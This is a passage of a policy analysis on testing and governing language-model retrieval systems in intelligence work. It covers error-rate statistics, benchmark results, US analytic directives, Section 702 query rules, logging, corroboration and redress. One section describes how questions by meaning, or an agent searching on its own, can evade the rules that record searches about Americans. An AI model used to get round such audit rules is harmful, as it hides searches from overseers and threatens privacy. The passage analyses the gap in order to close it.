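An agency that measured only citations would choose the last system in the table, which left out 94% of the essential facts. An analyst would find few mistakes in its answers and might never learn about the customs inspection.

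These scores partly reflect strict rules. In the multilingual test, a sentence passed only if every article it cited supported all of it, so a sound sentence that combined details from two hotel bills and cited both would have failed. In the other test, assessors checked only the first citation for each sentence. The systems date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

Automatic grading gave much higher scores than the mainly human assessment. In the multilingual test, grading software found support for 96% of one system's sentences, while the assessors found support for 56%. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is close to a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. That conclusion fits the software's scores better than the assessors', since no system scored above 64% with the assessors.

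The software ranked the systems in roughly the same order as the assessors. It can therefore help a developer choose between two versions, but it can't show whether an error rate is below 1 in 2,000. For that, the agency needs human graders, or questions whose answers a program can compare exactly, such as a date or whether two records concern the same person.

### Repeating and rewording the questions

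A system may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. They scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to answer every question but did not do so consistently.

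Even the lower figure can't replace an agency's own test. Google's researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary questions. Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters much more to an agency that searches photographs than to one that searches typed reports. None of the questions requires a model to search an archive or tell two Melniks apart.

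The same average can also describe different systems. Suppose two systems each answer the same 1,000 questions ten times, and each averages 97% correct. The first gets the same 30 questions wrong every time. Testers may find that all 30 involve Arabic names, and the agency can then send such questions to a linguist. The second makes its errors at random and gets only about 74% of the questions right on all ten tries (0.97¹⁰). The agency can't predict which question the second system will get wrong next, but asking the question again will often expose the error.

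Testers should therefore repeat every question and change its wording. For a pair who never met, they might ask:

- "Did Melnik meet Keller in March?"
- "Did Keller meet Melnik in March?"
- "Is there any record of the two men together in March?"
- "Where did Melnik and Keller meet in March?", which assumes that they met

The system passes only if it never reports a meeting. If it fails only on the last wording, which is a leading question, the agency can train analysts to avoid such questions.

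Google's researchers published only about a fifth of their questions, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the whole test. An agency should withhold most of its questions from its supplier for the same reason.

### How many questions are enough

A system that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, this chance is about 5%, so a test with no errors in 3,000 trials supports the claim that the error rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. In general, when a test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without an error.

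If the system makes some errors, the limit rises. The table gives the highest error rate consistent with each result, again with 95% confidence.

| Independent trials | No errors | 1 error | 3 errors | 10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% | 0.57% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.026% | 0.057% |

A unit that can tolerate one false link in 2,000 answers needs about 6,000 trials without a false link before its analysts rely on the system. If a person takes five minutes to grade each answer, 6,000 answers would take 500 hours and 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half for one person. A program can grade the answers to tens of thousands of questions about whether two records match, but a person still has to read and grade a five-paragraph answer about a shipment.

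The trials must also be independent. Asking 300 questions ten times each gives 3,000 answers but much less information than 3,000 different questions would. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of answers, m is the number of times testers ask each question, and r is the correlation between repeated answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.5, the 3,000 answers are worth about 545 independent ones. Finding no errors would then support a rate below only about 0.55%. The same problem arises if testers write 3,000 questions about the same few invented people.

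Testers need enough trials for each important group. If they divide 3,000 questions equally among five languages, including Arabic, and see no errors, they can say that the overall error rate is probably below 0.1%. But with only 600 trials in Arabic, they can say only that the Arabic error rate is probably below 0.5%.

An agency that can't run enough trials to support its chosen limit shouldn't relax the limit. It can instead restrict how analysts use the system, for instance by requiring a second, independent source before anyone searches a home.

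### From the test to daily work

The next test compares analysts using their existing tools, the model alone, and analysts using the model. All three should answer the same questions, and the agency should choose at random which analysts get the model. The agency needs the first group to tell whether errors made with the model are worse than those analysts already make, and the second to tell whether analysts improve the model's answers or make them worse.

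Suppose analysts working alone miss 30% of the relevant records and report false links in 1% of their answers, while analysts using the model miss 15% but report false links in 3%. The agency could then approve the model for finding records to read but not for deciding who knows whom. It should also record how long each answer takes, because analysts with the model may do better only when they have time to check its citations.

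The system should then run alongside existing practice for a few months. Analysts answer their questions as before, the system answers the same questions separately, and nobody acts on its answers. Suppose the two agree on 1,850 of 2,000 questions. A separate team checks the records behind all 150 disagreements. It also checks a random 100 of the agreements, because the analyst and the system may have made the same mistake. If two of those 100 are wrong, probably about 37 of the 1,850 are, although a sample this small is consistent with anything from about five to 130.

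A parallel run also shows what analysts ask. If 20% of their questions contain a false assumption but only 2% of the test questions did, the agency has to recalculate the error rate.

Any change to the system can make these results out of date. A new model may be better on average but worse at Arabic names. A new translation program, a different way of splitting records into passages, or a large batch of seized data in an unfamiliar dialect can also make the system worse at some questions. The agency should repeat the full test for a new model and run a shorter one after smaller changes. It should also replace some questions each time, because developers will gradually adjust the system to the ones they know.

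Small increases in a system's error rate are hard to detect. Testers need about 3,800 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. They need fewer if both versions answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones.

### Tests of intelligence questions so far

The published test closest to an analyst's daily questions is probably the one by Solopova and colleagues. They gave six openly available models the right passages for 250 questions, so any errors came from reading the passages or writing the answers, not from the search. A model then graded the answers. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, but it gave flawed answers to 28% of factual questions, 38% of comparison questions, 47% of inference questions and 70% of questions about risk.

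Many of these flaws were minor, and about 9% of the answers contained serious unsupported statements. The 70% figure for risk questions is also very uncertain. Only about 4% of the questions concerned risk, so the figure is based on roughly ten answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The increase from factual questions to inferences is based on more answers. The study did not include the leading closed models, and Llama 3.3 is now old.

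A simple keyword search, tested separately, put the right report among its top ten results about 97% of the time. But those results contained, on average, only 89% of the passages needed for a factual question and 78% of those needed for a question about risk. An analyst who sees the right report cited may therefore wrongly assume that the search found every necessary passage.

In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on the work of analysts who investigate computer attacks. The models had to choose which reports deserved attention, search for more information and draft a report. Chen and colleagues object to multiple-choice tests because analysts rarely receive their tasks in that form. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a survey published in July 2026, no model in such a test wrote acceptable reports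 on complex questions about who was behind an attack. None of the papers in the survey demonstrated a system that fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which requires that every claim be traceable to a source, confidence levels be well judged, disagreements between sources be disclosed and an analyst review the work.

American agencies can grade such reports against Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, express uncertainty and separate facts from judgements. John Borek and Seth Marcotte used the official rating scale to compare Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled with those three tasks and did best on clear argument, relevance and the analysis of alternatives. A grader who gave one overall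 mark could easily let good writing make up for poor sourcing, as readers of the report on the Chinese ship seem to have done.

Other tests cover single skills. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge claims about such reports. Standard models were right only 48% to 54% of the time on nuanced claims, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary. The researchers suggest adding claims that depend on several documents, which an archive test would need. NSPDI's *Testing Time*, from the University of Virginia, examined 13 models on data that change over time and found that many struggled with the order of events. An agency could test this with questions about a phone that changed hands between two calls.

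Some prospective users of these systems are still looking for a way to test them. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence staff asks researchers how to verify that a model's summaries meet Directive 203 and can be traced to their sources.

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, is addressing part of this problem through *BENGAL*, a two-year programme beginning in 2026. The programme aims to detect hallucinations without suppressing sound inferences, stop models from revealing sensitive information, and draw reliable information from biased or deliberately corrupted sources. Four universities and IBM are developing the methods, and Los Alamos National Laboratory is among those testing them independently. IARPA's description of the programme gives no results yet. The teams' proposals were due in February 2024,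 so they planned around models now several generations old.

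## Rules and outside oversight for queries about people

Directive 203, which testers have used to grade reports by language models, is one of two directives that set standards for finished American intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, issued both before the agencies had language models, but they apply to a report no matter what software helped write it.

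### What the two directives require

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of Directive 203, requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, including the sources' age and motives and the chance of deception. Analysts must express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "likely" (55% to 80%), "very likely" (80% to 95%) and "almost certainly" (95% to 99%). Confidence levels describe how good the evidence is, and analysts may not give a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also distinguish what the sources contain from what they themselves assume or conclude, and acknowledge significant contrary information.

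ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires an endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source. The note must let a reader find the record and should cite the most original source that is fit to use. A report on Keller's shipment would therefore cite the informant's account itself and note that the informant was repeating what a dock worker had said. It would present the weapons claim as a judgement and mention the customs inspection.

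These rules have large gaps. Directive 206 covers only the types of report on a list agencies have agreed, so a chatbot's answer to one analyst falls outside it. Directive 203 does not apply to purely law enforcement information. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, an agency may issue a report without its sources and reissue it with them within 30 days. Under that exception, armed personnel could have boarded the Chinese ship weeks before anyone had to show where the nuclear claim came from.

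### Whether a language model can meet them

According to Just Security, a language model probably can't meet either directive, because its statements can't be traced to sources and its answers may change. This is true of a model answering from memory, but a system that retrieves records and cites them can meet some of the requirements.

| Requirement | What a retrieval system can do | What it can't guarantee |
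|---|---|---|
| A source the reader can find | Attach a record number and quote the words it relies on | That the words support the claim |
| The most original source | Follow stored links from a summary back to the recording | Anything, if nobody stored the links |
| Source quality | Copy the reliability note from the original report | A sound judgement of an informant nobody has assessed |
| Fact separate from inference | Label each sentence as reported or inferred | That the labels are right |
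| Likelihood | Use the fixed terms | That 55% to 80% of the claims it calls "likely" are true |
| Contrary information | Run searches for it | That the searches find it |

Neither directive requires a question to produce the same answer twice, so unstable answers are less of an obstacle than they seem. Human analysts would often fail that test too. Directive 206 already instructs agencies to preserve short-lived sources for at least a year, and gives the transcript of a chat session as an example. But an analyst should not cite a chatbot's answer as a source when the records it drew on are in the archive.

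Uncertainty is harder to handle because an analyst who sees "70%" for the claim that Melnik paid for the crates can't tell whether the model based it on one bank transfer or twenty. Until the agency has tested such figures, the analyst should choose the likelihood term and sign for it.

### The law on collecting and searching in the United States

Section 702, the law that let the NSA collect the messages of chosen foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one, was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders remain valid until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The surveillance court had renewed the programme in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). After that, without a new law, the government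 will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Congress had not renewed the law by 20 November. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Republican Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Opponents led by Democratic Senator Ron Wyden want to require a warrant for searches about Americans. A federal district court in New York has already held that the Constitution requires one (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but its ruling does not bind other courts.

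A larger store of data falls under Executive Order 12333, which permits bulk collection abroad without court supervision. Just Security points out that the FBI has no specific rules for searching this data for information about Americans, beyond a general requirement of a valid purpose. If Congress lets Section 702 end for good, agencies may rely more on this order, which would put some searches under looser rules. In June two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap.

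The rules on AI itself are even thinner. The Biden administration's framework for AI in national security called for risk and impact assessments. The government had rescinded it by July 2026, when Just Security referred to its successor as "whatever replaces it". The intelligence agencies have a general instruction that AI tools should let staff comply with the two directives. Congress has passed nothing on the use of language models with Section 702 data, and any ruling by the surveillance court on the subject is secret.

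The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviewed the bulk phone records programme, can no longer vote. Only one of its five seats was filled when its staff published the board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* in April 2026. The staff can still read secret files and question agencies, but no quorum has approved their conclusions.

### British and European rules

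In Britain, ministers and independent judges approve the most intrusive warrants, a commissioner inspects the agencies, and a special tribunal hears complaints. Privacy International found that broad national security exemptions let the agencies depart from several safeguards, including some in data protection law. It also found significant gaps in the main surveillance law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, partly because AI systems can learn and retain information. Retention matters most for a model trained on intercepts, which may still reproduce details from calls after the agency has deleted the recordings. A system that only retrieves records is easier to control, since deleting a record and its index entry removes it from later searches.

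The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them, but it does cover ordinary police work. The act bans using profiling or personality traits as the sole basis for predicting that someone will commit a crime. It also classes several other police uses as high-risk, although the duties for those uses have not yet taken effect. If an intelligence service lent its system to police for burglary cases, the act would cover that use.

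In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that laws in Hesse and Hamburg on police data analysis were unconstitutional. Hesse was using software from the American company Palantir to join and analyse police databases, and Hamburg had passed a similar law. The court reasoned that analysing records the police already hold can be a new intrusion, because the software may reveal things about people that no single record contains. The more data the police combine and the more open-ended the method, the stronger their grounds must be. They may use the most intrusive analysis only when there is a specific danger to something as important as a person's life.

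That test would suit language models better than the American one because it depends on what the software can reveal rather than on what someone types. But it binds German police forces and would not by itself govern an American or British agency.

### Questions that never mention a name

American rules require every search of Section 702 data to have a foreign intelligence purpose, have a factual basis for expecting to find such information, and be designed to avoid retrieving too much else. If the search uses a term associated with an American, such as a name or email address, the agency must also record the term. For these searches, the FBI must also write down a justification and get approval beforehand, and its own auditors and the Justice Department review every search afterward.

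The second layer exists because agents abused the system. They had searched for protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement. The FBI's searches about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, though the 2025 figure was about a third higher than 2024's, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

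A search by meaning can avoid the second layer. Suppose an analyst is investigating Keller, and an American named Laura Benson has written to Keller.

| Step | What the software does | Does a rule about typed names catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst types "Laura Benson" | Searches for her name | Yes |
| The analyst asks, "Who in the United States helps Keller move money?" | Finds passages about payments, and the model names Benson | No, because nobody entered her name |
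| The analyst asks, "What else does she want from him?" | The model answers from passages it already has | Probably not, because no new search takes place |
| An agent decides to look for more | Searches for her email address | Yes, if the software recognises the address as an American's |

The first layer still rules out a question about who is organising a lawful protest, because it has no foreign intelligence purpose, whether or not it contains a name. Just Security therefore slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that a model can in effect escape the limits on finding particular Americans by reading everyone's messages. But the FBI's auditors check only a sample of searches that don't use an American's details, so an improper question of this kind is much less likely to be discovered.

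A tool simpler than a language model has already allowed unrecorded searches about people. From 2014, an FBI system let agents pick a person from a list of those who appeared in their search results and read that person's messages. Agents did not have to give a reason, and the system did not record these choices as searches. In February 2025, the Justice Department decided that each choice was a new search, because the software ran a search using the person's account as the search term. The FBI switched the tool off and later rebuilt it to record each use.

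PCLOB's staff thought the risk to privacy had probably been minimal, since agents nearly always saw messages that their first search had already returned. The Brennan Center replies that nobody knows how many searches went uncounted, so neither the reported fall in searches during 2024 nor that year's high compliance rate is reliable. The staff are probably right about which messages agents could open. But the record was also supposed to show which Americans the agents chose to look at, and that information is gone.

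On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court issued an opinion. According to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, the court found similar tools at the FBI, NSA and CIA. It ordered agencies to re-engineer them, according to The American Prospect (2026). The opinion remains secret. In a letter to fellow senators, Wyden (2026) wrote that it describes "serious abuses" and that the administration had refused to release it by the date the Intelligence Committee's leaders requested. On 24 November the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain it.

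The Justice Department's reasoning would not cover a model that answers a follow-up question from text it has already retrieved. A better rule would require the software to record any answer that names or singles out an American as a search about that person, and require the analyst to give a reason before reading more of that person's messages.

If analysts asked 200,000 questions a year and 4% of the answers named an American, they would create 8,000 records. That is close to the number of FBI searches that auditors checked one by one in 2025. The bureau's internal team had seven auditors, so each would have had to check about 20 records a week.

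The main objection is that the software must distinguish Americans from other people, and archives often don't record who is American. Agencies would have to rely on presumptions, such as one based on a phone number's country code, and some would be wrong. The rule also has to cover people whose names the agency has hidden. Reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst must formally request the name. A model may infer the name from an employer and a travel date without any such request, so identifying the person this way should also create a record.

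### Logs and marks

An agency should automatically log each question, the answer, the numbers of the records the model read and the exact model version. Such a log would have shown in minutes where the football match in the West Midlands police report came from. An earlier ruling described by Lawfare offers a precedent for requiring one. In it, the surveillance court found it apparently unreasonable that agencies did not document why they searched for Americans.

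Storing the log costs little. An answer and the 50 passages behind it take up perhaps 100 kilobytes, so a million answers a year would fill about 100 gigabytes. The serious objection is that the log becomes a list of everyone the agency suspects, which a foreign spy would want and a dishonest official could misuse. The agency should therefore restrict access to the log more tightly than access to the archive itself, and record who reads it. Keeping the log for a year is not enough when someone may still be in prison because of an answer, so the agency should keep the entries for answers that led to action against a person for as long as that person can challenge the action.

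Readers of the Chinese ship report apparently took it for ordinary intelligence because of its format, so machine-written findings need a visible mark. Each statement needs its own, because a label at the top of a page is easily lost when somebody copies one paragraph. The software that produces reports has to print the mark in words, such as "machine-written, records not checked". It can also compare new drafts with the log of answers and restore missing marks, though it will miss statements that have been heavily reworded.

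Marks showing that AI helped write a report may soon lose their value if nearly every report carries one, because readers will ignore a label they see on every page. The mark should therefore record what a person has since done to check the report, such as "J. Ortega opened both cited records on 4 March". Even that mark is lost when someone repeats the report's claims aloud. The Home Affairs Committee found that senior officers in the West Midlands repeated false claims from Copilot aloud to the safety group and to parliament. Anyone who relies on a spoken briefing should ask for the written statement behind it.

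### Corroboration before anyone acts

Police and military forces should have evidence that does not depend on the model's answer or the records it was based on before they arrest someone, board a ship or attack a target. The police line-up in Detroit did not provide such evidence because the witness had seen only the video used for the software's match. A second intelligence report does not provide it either if both reports quote the same informant.

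A rule that only requires two sources is too weak. Suppose 1 in 100 of a system's hits is real, and passing an independent check multiplies the odds that a hit is real by 50. About 34% of the hits that pass would then be real. If 10 in 100 hits were real to begin with, the share would be about 85%. An officer should therefore start from the rate of real hits, estimate how likely the claim is given all the evidence, and be required to write the estimate down.

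Corroboration takes hours or days, and agencies will sometimes lose a suspect or a cargo while they wait. They can reasonably ask for an exception when a delay would probably cost lives. The exception should require a named officer to approve the action and record what corroboration was missing, and someone outside that officer's chain of command should review it within days. The 30-day rule for adding sources would not work here, because a source added later can't help someone who has already been killed. The exception should not apply when the only source for a strike is an unchecked machine-written claim, because the threat itself hasn't been established.

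### Counts, corrections and redress

Few agencies know how many of their leads point to innocent people, as the terrorist tips after 2001 showed. The figures they do publish mostly measure something else. *Section 702 By the Numbers*, a March 2026 government fact sheet, reports that 98.9% of the FBI's reviewed searches about Americans complied with the rules, but it does not show how often the information agents found was true.

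Agencies should number every lead and record its outcome, as the FBI could have done with those tips. Doing this for 10,000 leads would take about 167 hours at a minute each. The total must include unresolved cases. If 1,000 leads produce 20 confirmed suspects, 380 people cleared and 600 unresolved cases, the share of real leads could be anywhere from 2% to 62%. Reporting only the 380 cleared people would make the system look far better than the evidence supports.

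The counts should go to an outside body whose members can read secret files. They can be useful without being public, and even simple counts can give overseers reason to ask questions. According to PCLOB, the FBI's searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The increase might have an innocent explanation, but someone has to ask for it. PCLOB would be the obvious body to receive the counts if it had enough members to act. Until it does, inspectors general, the surveillance court and the intelligence committees in Congress would have to review them, and none of these routinely tracks individual false answers.

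When an agency discovers that a report is false, it should correct every copy. ODNI already requires procedures to find and correct errors in personal information. To correct every copy, the agency must know which reports, watchlists and merged files used the false statement, and who received them. A log makes that possible for copies inside the agency. Copies held by foreign partners are harder to correct, because the agency can send a correction but can't force the partners to read it.

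The agency should mark the false statement as withdrawn, remove it from ordinary searches, and keep one locked copy. Deleting every copy would destroy the evidence that a wronged person needs. The agency should then search for the person again, because another system may have indexed the old version.

Redress is the hardest requirement to reconcile with secrecy, because people can't complain about a false report they have never heard of. Notifying everyone an agency has wrongly suspected would also alert real suspects linked to them in the records. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal partly addresses this problem by examining secret files without confirming to the complainant that surveillance took place. The United States has a similar procedure for people in approved foreign countries.

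Both procedures mainly ask whether an agency broke the law, and a false link made in good faith may not be illegal. A person who loses their liberty, a job or a visa because of an AI answer should at least have a lawyer with security clearance who can see the log and challenge the facts. For people who suffered no visible harm, the most an agency can do may be to correct the record without telling them. This costs much less and would still stop the next analyst from finding the same false report.

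### When to suspend a system

The FBI suspends the access of employees it suspects of intentional or reckless misuse while it investigates. Software should face the same treatment, with conditions written before the system goes into use:

- Its rate of false links exceeds the limit the agency set before testing.
- The log stops working, or nobody can reconstruct an answer from it.
- The supplier changes the model before the agency has repeated the tests.
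- A false answer contributes to a detention or an attack.

The FBI's filter shows that shutting down a tool is practical but can be slow. Justice Department reviewers noticed the problem in August 2024, and the bureau switched the filter off the following February. A rule that a tool must stop until someone has settled whether it records its searches would have prevented six months of missing records.

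Analysts who depend on a system will object that losing it suddenly is also dangerous. The agency can often disable one function, such as naming links between people, and leave translation running. It also needs to maintain an older search tool and keep staff trained to use it, which costs money every year without a visible benefit. Agencies should not punish analysts for reporting false answers, because the conditions for suspending a system depend on those reports.

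### Matching requirements to the consequence

The same answer can need very different checks, depending on what somebody does with it. Each row below adds to the ones above it.

| Use of the answer | Added requirements |
|---|---|
| Rough translation, or sorting records for an analyst to read | Automatic log; mark on the text |
| An answer that one analyst uses as a lead | Citations; sample checks; a recorded outcome |
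| Naming a person in a report or on a watchlist | A named person opens every cited record and checks the identity; correction of all copies |
| Search, arrest, detention or boarding | Independent evidence; approval by a named officer; access to redress |
| Use of force | A second person verifies the target from original records without seeing the answer; recent evidence that the target has not changed |

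Translation comes first in the table because most translations only help an analyst decide what to read. A translation that police use to justify an arrest belongs in the fourth row, and a linguist should listen to the recording. The agency has to look at how people use a tool, because staff will find uses that its buyer didn't plan.

### The agencies' case

Agencies argue that these programmes prevent harm and that every added step has drawbacks. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained NSA reporting from Section 702. PCLOB's staff learned of threats to life and infrastructure that agencies had averted partly through searches about Americans. Outsiders can't check those cases, and the 63% figure measures use rather than accuracy, but the programme probably has some value.

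There is also evidence that oversight can discourage proper work. Government officials told PCLOB's staff that the fall in FBI searches might partly reflect paperwork, tiredness with audits and fear of punishment for a mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, highlights the same worry. This is a good argument against making a supervisor approve every question to a chatbot, but a weak one against automatic logs and marks, which take no time from the analyst, or against checks that apply only when someone is about to lose their liberty or life.

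Secrecy justifies keeping sources, search methods and most individual cases from the public, but not keeping error counts from judges, inspectors and legislators who already have clearance. It is also a poor reason to withhold a court's interpretation of the law, since the government can remove the operational details and publish the rest. Because the March opinion is unpublished, members of Congress are left to vote on search rules that most of the public, and people designing search tools outside government, can't read.

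One argument against requiring corroboration is that China and Russia will not wait for it, so an agency that does will lose. This argument is strongest when an attack takes minutes and the response is easy to reverse, such as blocking an internet address during a computer intrusion. An agency can then let software act first and check afterwards, provided it keeps the log and quickly unblocks anyone it blocked by mistake. Boarding another country's ship can't be undone, so a rival's speed doesn't justify the United States sending armed people onto a Chinese vessel before someone has read its manifest.
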